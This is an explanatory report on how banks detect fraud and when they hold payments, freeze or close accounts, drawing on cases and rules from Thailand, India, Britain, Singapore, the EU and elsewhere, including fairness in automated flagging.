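Featurespace's model caught more fraud at a looser threshold but raised many more false alerts. At five false alerts for each fraud caught, it found 43% of the missed fraud, according to Financial IT's *Featurespace's Pilot with Pay.UK Again Demonstrates the Potential for National Payments Systems* (2024). At ten, it found 68.8%, according to the company's website. For every 100 missed frauds, the looser setting catches about 26 more and adds about 470 false alerts, or 18 for each extra fraud. About 9% of all alerts at that setting are fraud, which is above the 8% minimum for a £200 wrong flag, but only about 5% of the added alerts are, so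 they fall short. These calculations are approximate because the company's percentages may measure the value of fraud instead of the number of payments. A bank should judge each loosening of the threshold by the alerts it adds, not by the average over all alerts.

Better models can reduce the burden on customers. The Payments Association's *AI in payments* (2025) reports Featurespace's claim that its neural networks cut declined payments by 76% while detecting as much fraud. Business Weekly's *Featurespace and Pay.UK pilot takes scam-busting tech to new heights* reports that a later model raised detection in the pilot to 56% at the same 5:1 ratio. Both claims come from Featurespace, which sells the models, and neither article explains how the company measured these results.

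Outsiders cannot easily judge how well firms score payments because firms publish so little. Ostroukhov and colleagues give only relative improvements for Revolut's model, saying that absolute figures are commercially sensitive. Zeimarani and colleagues found no public figure for how much fraud firms prevent in practice by scoring outgoing payments. A regulator could fill this gap without collecting any customer data by requiring each firm to publish its detection rate, false-positive rate and number of interventions.

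### Why good results fade

Criminals learn from each refusal. Han and colleagues describe one who made three attempts from the same internet address, changing the card after the first refusal and both the card and the device after the second. The third payment went through 120 seconds after the first attempt. In the cluster of histories typical of this pattern, the median gap between attempts was 4.8 minutes, so a model that Ant updated weekly would be far too slow to respond by itself. A limit on repeated attempts from one address would be faster and easier to explain.

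Other criminals prepare an account by making routine payments before they misuse it. Investment scammers do something similar with the victim's own record. UK Finance notes that these scams often start with small payments that do not look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. Once the woman has sent £2,000 to her new friend's account, her later payments to it no longer go to a new payee.

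The mix of fraud changes too. In Britain, scams by people posing as police or bank staff have declined, while the number of payments in advance-fee scams doubled between 2024 and 2025. A model trained mainly on older cases would be tuned to an outdated mix of fraud. Revolut limited its training data to 25 months partly because older behaviour may no longer resemble current behaviour. Banks therefore have a practical reason, as well as a legal one, not to keep all their customer data.

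Genuine customers also change how they pay, so a fixed threshold can start to produce far more alerts. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* resets the threshold from recent scores to keep the false-alarm rate within a budget. This protects customers from a sudden surge in alerts, but it does not keep precision constant. If fraud halves, the bank will interrupt almost as many innocent people to catch half as many criminals. The bank should therefore also recalibrate its scores against recently confirmed fraud, and raise the threshold when the chance of fraud at that threshold falls below *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*).

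Specialists at The Payments Association's event recommended running a new model silently alongside the old one, then giving it 5% of transactions, before it takes over. After the switch, a bank could keep the old model running on a small random share of payments. It could then compare losses and false alerts between the two groups to see whether the new model's advantage lasts, which a single trial at launch cannot show.

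## Holding payments and freezing accounts

Once a payment's score passes the threshold, the bank must choose between warning the customer, asking her a question, holding the payment for a while, holding a sum that has already reached an account, and freezing the whole account. A mistake does more harm with each successive response, so each calls for stronger evidence and a better remedy.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | What the customer should get |
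|---|---|---|
| Warning | One unusual feature, such as a large payment to a new payee | A message about the specific scam, which she can dismiss |
| Question | Several signs together, such as a new payee and a long incoming call | A short conversation, after which the bank pays or explains why not |
| Short hold on a payment | Specific grounds to suspect this payment, which staff record | Notice at once, a deadline, and repayment of any late fees |
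| Hold on a sum received | A traced link between that sum and a suspected fraud | Use of the rest of the account, and release on a fixed date unless new evidence appears |
| Freeze | Evidence that the account holder is helping criminals, or that a criminal controls the account | Money for living costs, review by a person within a day, and an appeal outside the bank |

Holding a payment requires evidence about the money, but freezing an account requires evidence about its holder, because a freeze also blocks wages and rent unrelated to the fraud. The threshold formula gives rough figures for an average British scam. A hold that would cost an innocent customer £200 is justified if the chance of fraud is at least 8%, while a freeze that would cost her £1,000 in missed bills and lost earnings requires 30%. The threshold for a freeze should be higher still, because a hold on the disputed sum would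 already have saved most of the money. The freeze is worth its extra harm only if the account contains more stolen money or is likely to receive more.

Banks often have very little time to decide whether to hold a payment. According to figures from Thailand's central bank, reported by the business news site bangkokbiznews (2026), stolen money leaves the first mule account after two minutes on average and the banking system within three. Victims take about 30 hours to notice or report the fraud, and only about 11% call in time to stop the money.

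A bank that waits for a complaint will usually find the account empty, and acting within two minutes requires software. This is a good reason to allow an automatic hold before anyone has reviewed the case. The review should still happen promptly, because the case remains urgent for the customer even though the hold has removed the urgency for everyone else.

### Thailand, September 2025

A 2025 royal decree requires Thai banks to suspend transactions that may involve mule accounts. When a victim reports a fraud, officials and banks trace the money to the first mule account and then to the accounts that received it next, so that they can return what is left. According to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025), they began tracing money further in September 2025 and so suspended more accounts.

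Tracing stolen money through more accounts led to honest shops. In The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), the head of Thailand's cybercrime police said criminals had begun using stolen money to buy goods from unsuspecting sellers, then reselling the goods for cash. A shop could deliver a refrigerator and then lose access to the payment. But some sellers had staged fake sales for a commission, so a receipt alone did not prove innocence. In another case, scammers sent 100,000 baht (about $3,000) to a child's account, pretended it was a mistake, and persuaded the child to forward it.

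In The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), the digital ministry said that banks were holding only the suspect amount and that a full freeze required a formal police order. But Thai Newsroom's *merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) reports that some customers had lost access to their whole accounts and others had negative balances. The central bank said negative balances appeared when police ordered a hold larger than the balance. The cybercrime chief said that banks automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's explanation.

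#### The move to cash

Complaints spread on social media over the weekend of 13 and 14 September. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) describes people queuing at cash machines and food stalls putting up signs refusing transfers. The fear spread beyond people whose accounts had been frozen. The president of the Restaurant Association told Mornkum and Wiriyapong (2025), in *Frozen bank account fears hamper QR codes*, that none of its members had had an account frozen.

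Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that a politician, citing central bank statistics, counted 127 billion baht (about $3.8 billion) in banknotes withdrawn from the central bank in September 2025, out of 161 billion from July to November. He linked the cash to the coming election. According to the article, the Bank of Thailand attributed the surge to fear of freezes and said payments had returned to normal by October. The timing better fits the central bank's explanation. Customers whom no bank had flagged also changed how they paid, a harm that the threshold formula leaves out.

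#### Disputed totals

Reports differ on how many accounts Thai banks froze. Tomas (2025), in *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers’ Accounts*, gives a figure of more than three million. Officials counted about 10,000 suspensions in the week of 7 to 11 September and saw no significant increase, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). The Nation later reported the digital minister as saying that 1,183,326 accounts had been frozen between November 2023 and January 2026. The three million may have been a running total of suspected mule accounts, in which case it would be little help in estimating how many were frozen in September.

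Officials also argued that few of the affected customers were innocent. They released only 11 of the just over 100 cases they reviewed on 14 September, because most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money. This is weak evidence of guilt, since a shop that unknowingly sold a refrigerator to a scammer has the same link. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) quotes the central bank attributing the low number to "verification limitations" instead. Of more than 1,300 people who asked a government centre to unblock their accounts, only 300 had supplied the necessary information.

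#### Holding only the disputed sum

On 15 September the central bank and the banks' association promised to release innocent customers' money within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Banks would hold only the disputed sum, for up to seven days unless police found grounds to seize it. They would notify the customer by text or in the app the same night. Reviewers would meet three times a day and start with small balances and merchants who regularly received payments for goods. The central bank also promised a system to release innocent customers' accounts without waiting for a complaint.

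These were sensible changes, but they don't settle who should bear the loss when both the victim and the seller are innocent. English law generally lets a seller who supplied goods in good faith keep the payment, even if the buyer had stolen the money. On that approach, a bank should hold a payment to a seller only long enough to check that the sale was real.

#### What happened in 2026

The waits became shorter, but the campaign did not shrink. Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) covers closures from October 2025 to June 2026, about 9,000 a week. In May the police counted 3.56 million listed mule accounts, according to Thairath Online's *Crackdown on Mule Accounts* (2026). About 829,000 of them were "dark" accounts under prosecution, and 1.5 million were "brown" accounts, which banks had flagged because money flowed between them and mule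 accounts. Honest merchants are most likely to end up in the brown group, but the police gave no estimate of how many had.

Thairath Online's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) describes the same 3.56 million as suspended accounts containing about 8 billion baht. The average is about 2,250 baht ($67) per account, as one would expect if most mule accounts were already empty when they were suspended.

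Thai losses from scams in which victims sent the money themselves fell from 8.59 billion baht in the second quarter of 2024 to 1.81 billion two years later, according to central bank figures reported by the news site RYT9 (2026). Police put losses in 2026 at 40 to 50 million baht a day, about twice the central bank's 20 million, but their figures also show a fall. Freezes may well have contributed, but so may other measures from the same period, including blocks on suspicious phone numbers and stricter company registration. No published figures separate their effects.

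The government has moved back towards freezing everything a suspect owns. Under a plan reported in Khaosod English's *DE Minister Steps Up Crackdown on Online Scammers* (2026), every bank would suspend a listed person's accounts at once, and officials could suspend high-risk accounts before any victim complained. Someone whose accounts were suspended by mistake could call a hotline to verify their identity. But a wrongly listed shopkeeper, whose identity is rarely in doubt, has to prove where a payment came from.

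Getting off the list can also be slow. The central bank said in August that a customer may have to apply to the anti-money-laundering office, the cybercrime police or one or more banks, depending on the category. If victims have complained to banks but not to the police, the customer must clear each account involved at each bank before her name comes off. RYT9 reported that the government agreed on 3 December to connect the banks' systems by the end of March 2027 so that freezes take effect faster. The same connection could carry releases just as quickly if the government required it.

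### India's frozen accounts

In India, small disputed payments have locked people out of whole accounts for months. When a victim reports a fraud, police ask the banks the money passed through to block it. In the Delhi High Court case *Tanmay Maini versus State, NCT of Delhi* (2026), a victim had lost Rs 128,368, of which Rs 21,674 (a little over $200) reached a student through another account. The student said it was payment for his mother's decorating work. The bank told him it was holding that sum, but it blocked his entire account. At the hearing in April, the state's lawyer agreed that the police would have the bank hold only the Rs 21,674.

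The student relied on two earlier rulings from the same court, *Neelkanth Pharma Logistics* (2025) and *Malabar Gold* (January 2026). *Malabar Gold* held that disproportionate freezes are arbitrary and violate the constitutional rights to livelihood and trade, particularly where the account holder is not a suspect. The Delhi High Court quoted that ruling in *Kailash Chand Sondhi versus National Cyber Crime Co-ordination Center & Ors* (2026). Sondhi had received Rs 20,000 for visa services, and the customer complained. Police got two of his accounts frozen, but six months later they had neither registered a case against him nor questioned him. In May the judge ordered the banks to lift both freezes and hold only the Rs 20,000.

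Banks sometimes freeze more than the police ask. IndiaLaw's *Banks as Custodians, Not Arbiters* describes a case in which police in two states asked IndusInd Bank to hold Rs 15,000 and Rs 10,000 in a customer's account. The bank froze the whole account, including the customer's salary, because it feared more requests would follow. In June 2026 the Karnataka High Court ruled that a bank carrying out a police order has only the power the order gives it, and limited the hold to Rs 25,000.

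The bank had some reason to worry. A mule account would attract complaints from distant states, as this one did, and a mule who loses only the disputed sum can go on receiving stolen money. The student's account was also under scrutiny in a second state. The courts left police free to order a wider freeze if they investigate and find evidence, which is reasonable provided that the police do investigate.

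*Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that in August the court restated strict rules for police notices, drawing on its February judgment. A notice must name the amount and give the bank the case details, and police must inform a magistrate. The August case began with a disputed Rs 36,000 at one bank and led to freezes at several others, which stopped a building-materials trader from paying his suppliers. Bar and Bench's *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing* reports a similar framework, under which banks should ordinarily hold the disputed sum and leave the rest of the account usable.

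These rulings helped people who could take a case to a High Court, but that is a disproportionate remedy for a dispute over a few hundred dollars. The Allahabad judges said petitions had flooded their court. India's Home Ministry had issued a cheaper procedure in January 2026. The customer complains to the bank, which runs checks on her and, where appropriate, passes the complaint to the police within seven days. The investigating officer considers it, a district officer reviews the decision, and the customer can appeal to a state officer. The procedure also tells banks to lift a hold after 90 days if no court or official has ordered the money returned to a victim.

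The procedure is much slower than the Thai target of four hours, and the officer who requested the hold may be the first person to consider the complaint. Many customers did not know the procedure existed, so the Allahabad judges ordered banks in their region to display it in branches and online. A petition to India's Supreme Court calls for uniform national rules on freezing and releasing accounts, which would spare each High Court from writing its own.

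### Stopping victims from paying

The Thai and Indian measures mostly affect people who receive money, while Britain and Singapore have created powers over people about to send it.

British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024 the law has let them take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. The bank must have those grounds by the end of the next business day. It must also pay any interest or charges that the delay causes and, unless the law forbids it, tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and anything she needs to do. The delay could still cause someone to lose a house purchase, which is a bigger loss than the interest.

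A four-day hold may be enough to expose a caller posing as the police, whose story depends on panic. Like other delays, it is less likely to work against a romance or investment scam. When the hold ends, the bank has to make the payment or refuse it.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, goes much further. Police can order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if they reasonably believe the person is about to pay a scammer and the order is necessary to protect them. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for 30 days each. The person can ask for money to live on and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The government presented the power as a last resort for victims who refuse to believe their bank, family or police.

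The main objection is that the state overrides an adult's choice about her own money without showing that she lacks the mental capacity to make it. A competent adult may gamble her savings or give them to a dubious church, and the police can't stop her. Supporters reply that a victim who believes she is investing in a real fund or helping a real lover has not chosen to give her money to a criminal, so stopping the payment protects what she actually wants.

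The reply is persuasive when the police are right about the facts, but much weaker when they are wrong, for instance because her partner abroad is real, or when the woman accepts that she may be dealing with a criminal and wants to take the risk. A court, or at least an official outside the police, should therefore hear the appeal. The restriction should start with payments to the suspected scammer and to new payees, so that she can still pay her usual bills without asking a police officer.

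### Notice, reasons and a human decision

A customer cannot challenge a hold she doesn't know about or understand. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions authorised by law to prevent fraud, but the law must include safeguards. A freeze that blocks someone's salary almost certainly has significant enough effects for the right to apply, while a two-hour delay to a small payment probably doesn't.

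Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores make this right harder to avoid. In Case C-634/21 (2023), a German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender decided. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. It also suggests that a decision is still automated if an employee confirms every alert without examining it.

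Case C-203/22 (2025) concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

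Australia's new rule is weaker. From 10 December 2026, an organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of automated decisions it makes that could significantly affect people, and the personal information it uses to make them, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This will help journalists and regulators compare banks. A customer whose account is frozen will learn from the policy that the bank uses software, but not why the software flagged her.

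In June 2026 an Australian court ordered HSBC Australia to pay A$35 million for failures in handling scams. Most of this, A$25 million, was for its handling of complaints and its communication with customers about reactivating frozen accounts. The other A$10 million was for inadequate scam controls. The bank's investigations had taken 144 days on average.

#### Do explanations help fraudsters?

Banks often object that if they explain why a payment failed, criminals will change the next one. This concern has some merit. Gilbert + Tobin describes attackers using AI to test a bank's controls, see which attempts succeed and adjust. A gang with hundreds of mule accounts could collect hundreds of explanations.

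But the gang already learns the most useful fact, whether the payment went through, and no bank can hide that. What a bank does need to protect is the exact rule, such as the amount or the number of attempts that triggers a hold. An innocent customer rarely needs to know it. She needs to know which payment is in question, what the bank suspects and how to answer. A Thai stallholder could receive this message in her banking app:

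> We are holding 4,000 baht that you received on 12 September because of a reported fraud involving the sender's account. You can use the rest of your money. Send us an order or delivery record here, and a member of staff will decide within four hours.

A mule who had seen that 4,000 baht was missing would learn almost nothing new from this message. It should appear in the app because scammers often send texts that announce a frozen account and give a number to call. Similarly, when a suspension is lifted, Thailand's anti-scam centre leaves it to the bank to notify the customer, so that nobody can impersonate the centre by phone.

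Sometimes even a limited explanation to the customer would alert a suspect or break the law, as it may when the bank has filed a suspicious activity report. The bank should then give its full reasons to an independent reviewer who can order the release of the money. It should also set a date by which it must either explain the hold to the customer or lift it.

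## Account closures and financial exclusion

A customer whose payment is on hold can expect a decision about it, but one whose account is closed usually gets her balance back with little explanation and has to find another bank. British banks may drop customers for commercial reasons if they give notice and don't discriminate unlawfully. Some refuse or drop a whole category of customers to avoid managing the risk of each one, which is called de-risking. People who can't find another bank face financial exclusion, meaning they lack usable access to basic accounts and payments.

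### Why banks drop honest customers

In *Debanked*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, Whyte (2024) explains closures through an imaginary customer, Susan Smith. Her account brings in £120 a year and costs £20 to run. The bank must also allow for the risk she poses, including the risk of a regulator's fine if she turns out to be a criminal. If she is an average risk, that allowance is £150 and the account loses £50 a year. If she is a low risk, the allowance is £50 and the account makes £50. Finding out which she is would cost £100 a year, more than the £50 the bank could make, so it closes the account without checking.

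Suppose software flags 1,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to criminals. Reviewing each account would cost the bank £100 and identify all 20. Each honest customer is worth £50 a year to the bank and would lose £200 in time and missed payments if their account were closed.

| | Review all 1,000 | Close all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | £100,000 | £0 |
| Bank's profit from the 980 honest customers | £49,000 | £0 |
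| Bank's result for the year | −£51,000 | £0 |
| Harm to honest customers | £0 | £196,000 |
| Result for everyone | −£51,000 | −£196,000 |

Closing every account saves the bank £51,000 but leaves the bank and its customers £145,000 worse off in total. A single review would pay for itself in just over two years, but reviews tend to recur because the cash deposits or foreign transfers that caused the first alert continue.

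Penalties also push banks towards closing accounts. A regulator may fine a bank that keeps a money launderer, but a bank that wrongly drops an honest customer rarely pays anything. If a review missed one criminal, a 1% chance of a £1 million fine would add £10,000 to the bank's expected cost of keeping the 1,000 customers.

Banks close small accounts first because a £100 review of a suspicious customer is worthwhile if she earns the bank £5,000 a year, but not if she earns it less than the review costs. This way of fighting crime therefore falls hardest on people with little money. Whyte lists among the likely targets sex workers, racecourse bookmakers, charities, small firms trading with poor countries and Britons living abroad.

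### How many accounts British banks close

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to report how many customers they drop mainly because of financial crime. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) gives 453,230 for 2024/25, ten times the 45,091 reported in 2016/17. The figure was 343,350 in 2021/22, fell the next year and has risen since.

The official series counts only account closures in which financial crime was the main concern, and it recorded 343,350 in 2021/22. Whyte says that in about half of these the bank could not satisfy itself that the customer was innocent, but that share is unreliable. It might separate unresolved doubts from positive suspicion, though the survey Whyte cites for it gives no such total.

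That survey, the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), asked 34 firms about the year to June 2023. Among the middle half of firms, closure rates ranged from 0.2% to 3.4% for personal accounts and from 1.0% to 6.9% for business accounts. The FCA did not calculate an overall average because some firms counted accounts and others customers, and a few supplied figures implying closure rates above 100%. The most common reasons for closing personal accounts included dormancy, suspected crime and abuse of staff. Missing documents were a more common reason for refusing or suspending accounts than for closing them.

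A customer who can't find a utility bill is not a suspect, so it is important to distinguish accounts closed over missing documents from those closed on suspicion. Banks often can't tell the two apart afterwards. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) describes brief or missing case files, and firms that recorded the reason for large numbers of decisions as "other".

So nobody can say how many of the 453,230 were innocent. Some were certainly mules, and criminals' growing use of mule accounts would raise the total even if banks made no more mistakes than before. An independent reviewer could estimate the innocent share by checking the banks' evidence for a random sample of closed accounts.

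### Do anti-money-laundering rules cause de-risking?

Whyte blames the rules, pointing out that closures rose after Britain tightened them in 2017. The timing fits, but online account opening and fraud were also growing.

Some American cases show a more direct link between monitoring requirements and account closures. In 2015, companies that send migrants' money to Somalia lost their bank accounts. According to *Understanding Debanking* (Anthony, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, a federal regulator had ordered one bank to close such accounts unless it could establish where the money came from and what it was for. Tracking the money would have cost the bank more than the accounts were worth.

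In *Heat versus Light* (2021), Nance, Tsingou and Kay argue that financial-crime rules explain only a small part of why banks close accounts. Their main evidence is about correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments on their behalf. The number of active correspondents fell by 22% between 2011 and 2019, but it had already been falling before the large American fines that supposedly frightened banks. Over the same period, the number of payment messages rose by about 45%.

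In a 2015 World Bank survey, 95% of large international banks named money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason for cutting off foreign banks. Only 48% of banking authorities and 19% of local and regional banks did, and both groups put more weight on low profits. Large banks have an interest in blaming regulation, so their answers deserve some scepticism.

The study is convincing about fines. The largest ones punished years of deliberate or systematic violations, often of sanctions, and HSBC's $1.9 billion penalty in 2012 equalled 0.07% of its assets. The study is less convincing about the cost of checks, because expensive checks can themselves make an account unprofitable. Susan Smith's account is unprofitable largely because it costs so much to establish that she is honest. The study also does not examine personal accounts. In the FCA's 2023 survey, the cost of financial-crime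 compliance was a common reason firms gave for turning away business customers.

Growth in world payments can also hide local damage. Barbados lost about a third of its links to foreign banks, and the value of its payments fell by 30% even though the number of payment messages rose. The fee for sending $200 home fell worldwide from roughly 9.5% in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017, but in Latin America and the Caribbean it rose from 5.9% in 2018 to 6.2% in 2019. Nance and colleagues acknowledge that remittances might have grown faster without de-risking.

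Evidence on charities is also mixed. In a representative American survey from 2016, two-thirds of non-profit organisations with international accounts reported banking problems, but only 15% had them regularly and only 14% thought the problem was getting worse. Delayed transfers went to Europe more often than to the Middle East, which is hard to explain by fear of terrorist financing alone.

Anthony reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the cause, that most closures are governmental. He calls a closure governmental if officials order it or if regulation makes the customer too expensive to serve, and operational if the bank acts for its own business reasons, such as repeated overdrafts. His other two types are political and religious.

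Part of this disagreement is about labels. Anthony would call Susan Smith's closure governmental, while a banker answering the World Bank's survey might have ticked "lack of profitability". His claim that most closures are governmental also rests on publicly reported cases, which over-represent disputes that reached the news. His doubt that political bias is common has stronger support. Reuters found that only 35 of 8,361 complaints about closures contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", though that search would have missed a complaint that mentioned a mosque but used none of those words.

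The cost of checking customers probably causes many closures of small accounts, while fines explain fewer closures than bankers suggest. Relaxing the rules would help customers who earn the bank almost enough to cover the cost of checking them, but it would not bring back banks that left a country because they earned too little there.

### Customers who cannot complete the checks

Some people lose access to banking because they can't prove who they are in the way a bank's software requires. The FCA's 2024 review describes banks that didn't tell applicants they could use other forms of identification. Other banks assumed that anyone with a learning disability needed a power of attorney. Homeless people may have no utility bill, and charities struggle with forms that have no place for a treasurer. About 1.1 million British adults had no payment account in May 2022, although some of them didn't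 want one.

Stricter checks against deepfakes and false identities may lead to more account closures. In July 2025 Vietnam's central bank announced a clean-up of accounts that had not passed a biometric check or had long been idle. *More than 86 million bank accounts to be terminated from September 1* (Viet Nam News, 2025) gives a total of about 200 million accounts, so banks apparently planned to delete more than two in five.

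According to Vietstock's *SBV moves to close dormant bank accounts to curb financial fraud* (2026), Vietnamese law in August 2026 still allowed banks to close an account only in a few situations, such as the owner's request, death or breach of the rules. The central bank was proposing to let banks also close accounts that had been idle for three years. Some banks had already adopted their own policies for suspending, converting or closing idle accounts.

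Many of the unverified accounts may have had real owners. The Investor's *Nationwide banking data 'cleanup' boosts digital payment security* (2025) put the number of verified individual records at 120.9 million in August 2025, and the total had reached 162.9 million by late June 2026. Vietnam has only about 100 million people, so these totals must count many people at more than one bank, and some of the increase will be new customers. Still, an increase of 42 million in ten months suggests that deleting the unverified accounts in September 2025 would have affected many people who were merely late to verify.

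Vietnam's restrictions on payments matter more to people who use their accounts. VietNamNet reports that from January 2026 banks had to suspend online transactions for customers without biometric verification, and that this particularly affected organisations. A rule the State Bank of Vietnam (2025) issued in August 2025 also requires new customers to appear in person. This is a strong defence against faked selfies but a serious obstacle for people who are housebound or live far from a branch. The published totals combine people who tried to verify and failed with accounts that nobody wanted, so they don't show how many people were excluded.

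### Names, religion and unequal errors

Checks can also burden some groups more than others. Dutch banks must keep money from people on sanctions lists, and their software searches payments for suspicious names and places. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that the country's human rights monitor ruled in July 2024 that ING had discriminated against two customers. In one case the bank had blocked a €100 transfer because the recipient had an Arabic name. Arabic names can be spelled several ways in Latin letters, so software that accepts near matches will stop payments involving many people who merely share a common name with a suspect.

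The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) found that 61.8% of the bank reports of unusual transactions it examined were about people with foreign-sounding surnames, far above the proportion of people with a migration background. The auditors couldn't explain the gap and said it might have causes other than discrimination.

The auditors' interviews provide better evidence of unfairness. Banks asked mosques about the purpose and source of transactions even when no cash or foreign transfer was involved, but did not ask the Catholic and Protestant churches interviewed. Most businesses in hospitality, a sector with a high risk of money laundering, did not find the checks strict. The auditors accepted that treating groups differently could be justified if it worked, but found that nobody knew whether it did. The banks therefore could not show suitability, as the proportionality test requires.

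In a 2022 US poll analysed in *Banking While Muslim* (Chouhoud, 2023), 27% of Muslims said they had ever had trouble with a bank, compared with 12% of the general public. Among those who had, 29% of Muslims and 2% of the public said the bank had told them that international transactions were restricted. Anthony infers that geography is a more likely cause than faith, and Chouhoud allows that Muslims may make more of the transfers that attract scrutiny.

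The poll can't settle this, because it relies on people's own accounts and doesn't compare customers who made similar payments. Some results don't fit either explanation. Muslims born in America reported trouble more often than those born abroad (35% against 12%), and white Muslims more often than Arab Muslims (42% against 14%). Banks questioned the Dutch mosques even about domestic payments, which weakens the geographical explanation, at least in the Netherlands.

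#### Measuring the errors

When a bank scores two groups of customers for signs of money-mule activity, each group's share of the alerts does not measure how often the scoring is wrong for that group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Mules | 900 | 300 |
| Mules flagged | 540 | 180 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 4,860 | 1,620 |
| Precision | 10% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 0.54% | 1.6% |

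The model catches 60% of money mules in both groups, and an alert is equally likely to be correct in both. Yet an innocent person in group B is three times as likely to be flagged, because mules are more common in that group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can have equal precision, equal false-positive rates and equal detection rates at the same time. A bank has to decide which inequality matters most, and for innocent customers it is the difference in false-positive rates.

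A bank can fairly easily estimate how often it wrongly flags innocent customers in a particular group. Almost every customer is innocent, so the bank can divide the number of people in the group it flagged and later cleared by the group's total number of customers. This requires data on who belongs to each group, which banks usually don't record and shouldn't start recording in customer files. An outside statistical body could match customers to groups and return only totals. Reviewers may also be slower to clear people with foreign names, so some reviewers should judge files with the names removed.

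Counting the mules the model missed is harder, because the bank has to investigate a random sample of customers nobody flagged. Without that sample, the base rates are suspect. If the bank has always investigated group B more closely, it will have found more mules there, even if mules are no more common in that group.

A bank can run a simpler test without customer data by putting the same invented payment through its software twice, changing only the payee's name. If a Dutch name passes and an Arabic one doesn't, the name caused the alert. For sanctions checks, the bank should then ask for a second identifier, such as a date of birth, before it stops a payment.

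### Do the remedies work?

#### A right to a basic account

Britain's nine largest banks and building societies must offer a free account without an overdraft to people who can't get an ordinary one. Customers held 7.36 million of these basic accounts in June 2023, but some of them would have found an account without this requirement, so the total doesn't measure its effect.

Refusal rates are also a poor measure of exclusion. Among the middle half of providers they ranged from 1.0% to 35.7%, and the FCA's 2024 review traced much of the difference to record-keeping. Some banks run crime checks before a customer applies for a basic account, so people who fail those checks are not counted as refusals. The FCA also found no sign that banks mentioned basic accounts to customers they were dropping for reputational reasons, although banks cannot lawfully refuse a basic account on those grounds.

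A bank can still refuse a basic account if opening it would be unlawful, so the right to one helps people with poor credit more than those who fail identity or crime checks. The right also excludes businesses and charities. France gives residents a right to an account, with a quick appeal. Belgium extends the right to businesses, which might have helped firms like the Somali money senders.

Anthony opposes mandatory accounts because he thinks private banks should choose their customers. But the state orders banks to perform these checks, so it has some responsibility for the people the checks exclude. Whyte suggests that taxpayers pay for the checks instead. That would make all 980 honest customers in the earlier example worth keeping, though banks would then have less reason to avoid pointless reviews.

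#### Notice and reasons

Since 28 April 2026, with some exceptions, British providers have had to give 90 days' notice of an account closure, up from 60, along with specific reasons and details of any right to complain to the ombudsman, according to CMS's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025/688*. The ombudsman can order a bank to keep or reopen an account.

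The rules are too new for there to be reliable evidence of their effect. Longer notice gives customers time to move their salaries and bills but doesn't affect the bank's decision to close an account. A duty to give reasons might affect it, because it makes mass closures more expensive. In the earlier example, once an individual explanation costs more than about £52, the bank is better off reviewing the 1,000 accounts than closing them all. Banks could respond by rejecting more applicants, so the FCA should monitor refusals as well as closures.

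#### Simplified checks

In February 2025 FATF changed its standards to require "proportionate" measures and to encourage simplified checks where the risk is low. This addresses the cause of Susan Smith's problem. If each review costs £49 or less, the bank no longer loses money by keeping the 1,000 customers. A bank could accept a letter from a homeless shelter as proof of address and cap the account at a few hundred pounds a month so that it is of little use to criminals.

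It is not known whether the change has reduced refusals, and an earlier revision gives reason for caution. In 2016 FATF withdrew its claim that non-profit organisations were "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist financing. Nance and colleagues report that two years later, compliance staff at a large international bank complained that American examiners still asked for lists of the non-profits it served. Customers will not notice a difference until national supervisors change what they ask of banks.

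#### The American order on fair banking

President Trump's executive order of August 2025 addresses account closures based on political or religious views or on lawful business activities. Under the order, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed the nine largest. The review, published in October, found that all nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services on these grounds, including restrictions on coal, oil and firearms companies (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026).

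The head of the OCC called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination, and the headline of CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* (2026) repeats the claim. But a policy restricting lending to coal mines does not prove that a bank dropped anyone for being conservative or Christian. The British regulator examined samples of individual files and found no closures for political views, though it warned that poor records limited that finding.

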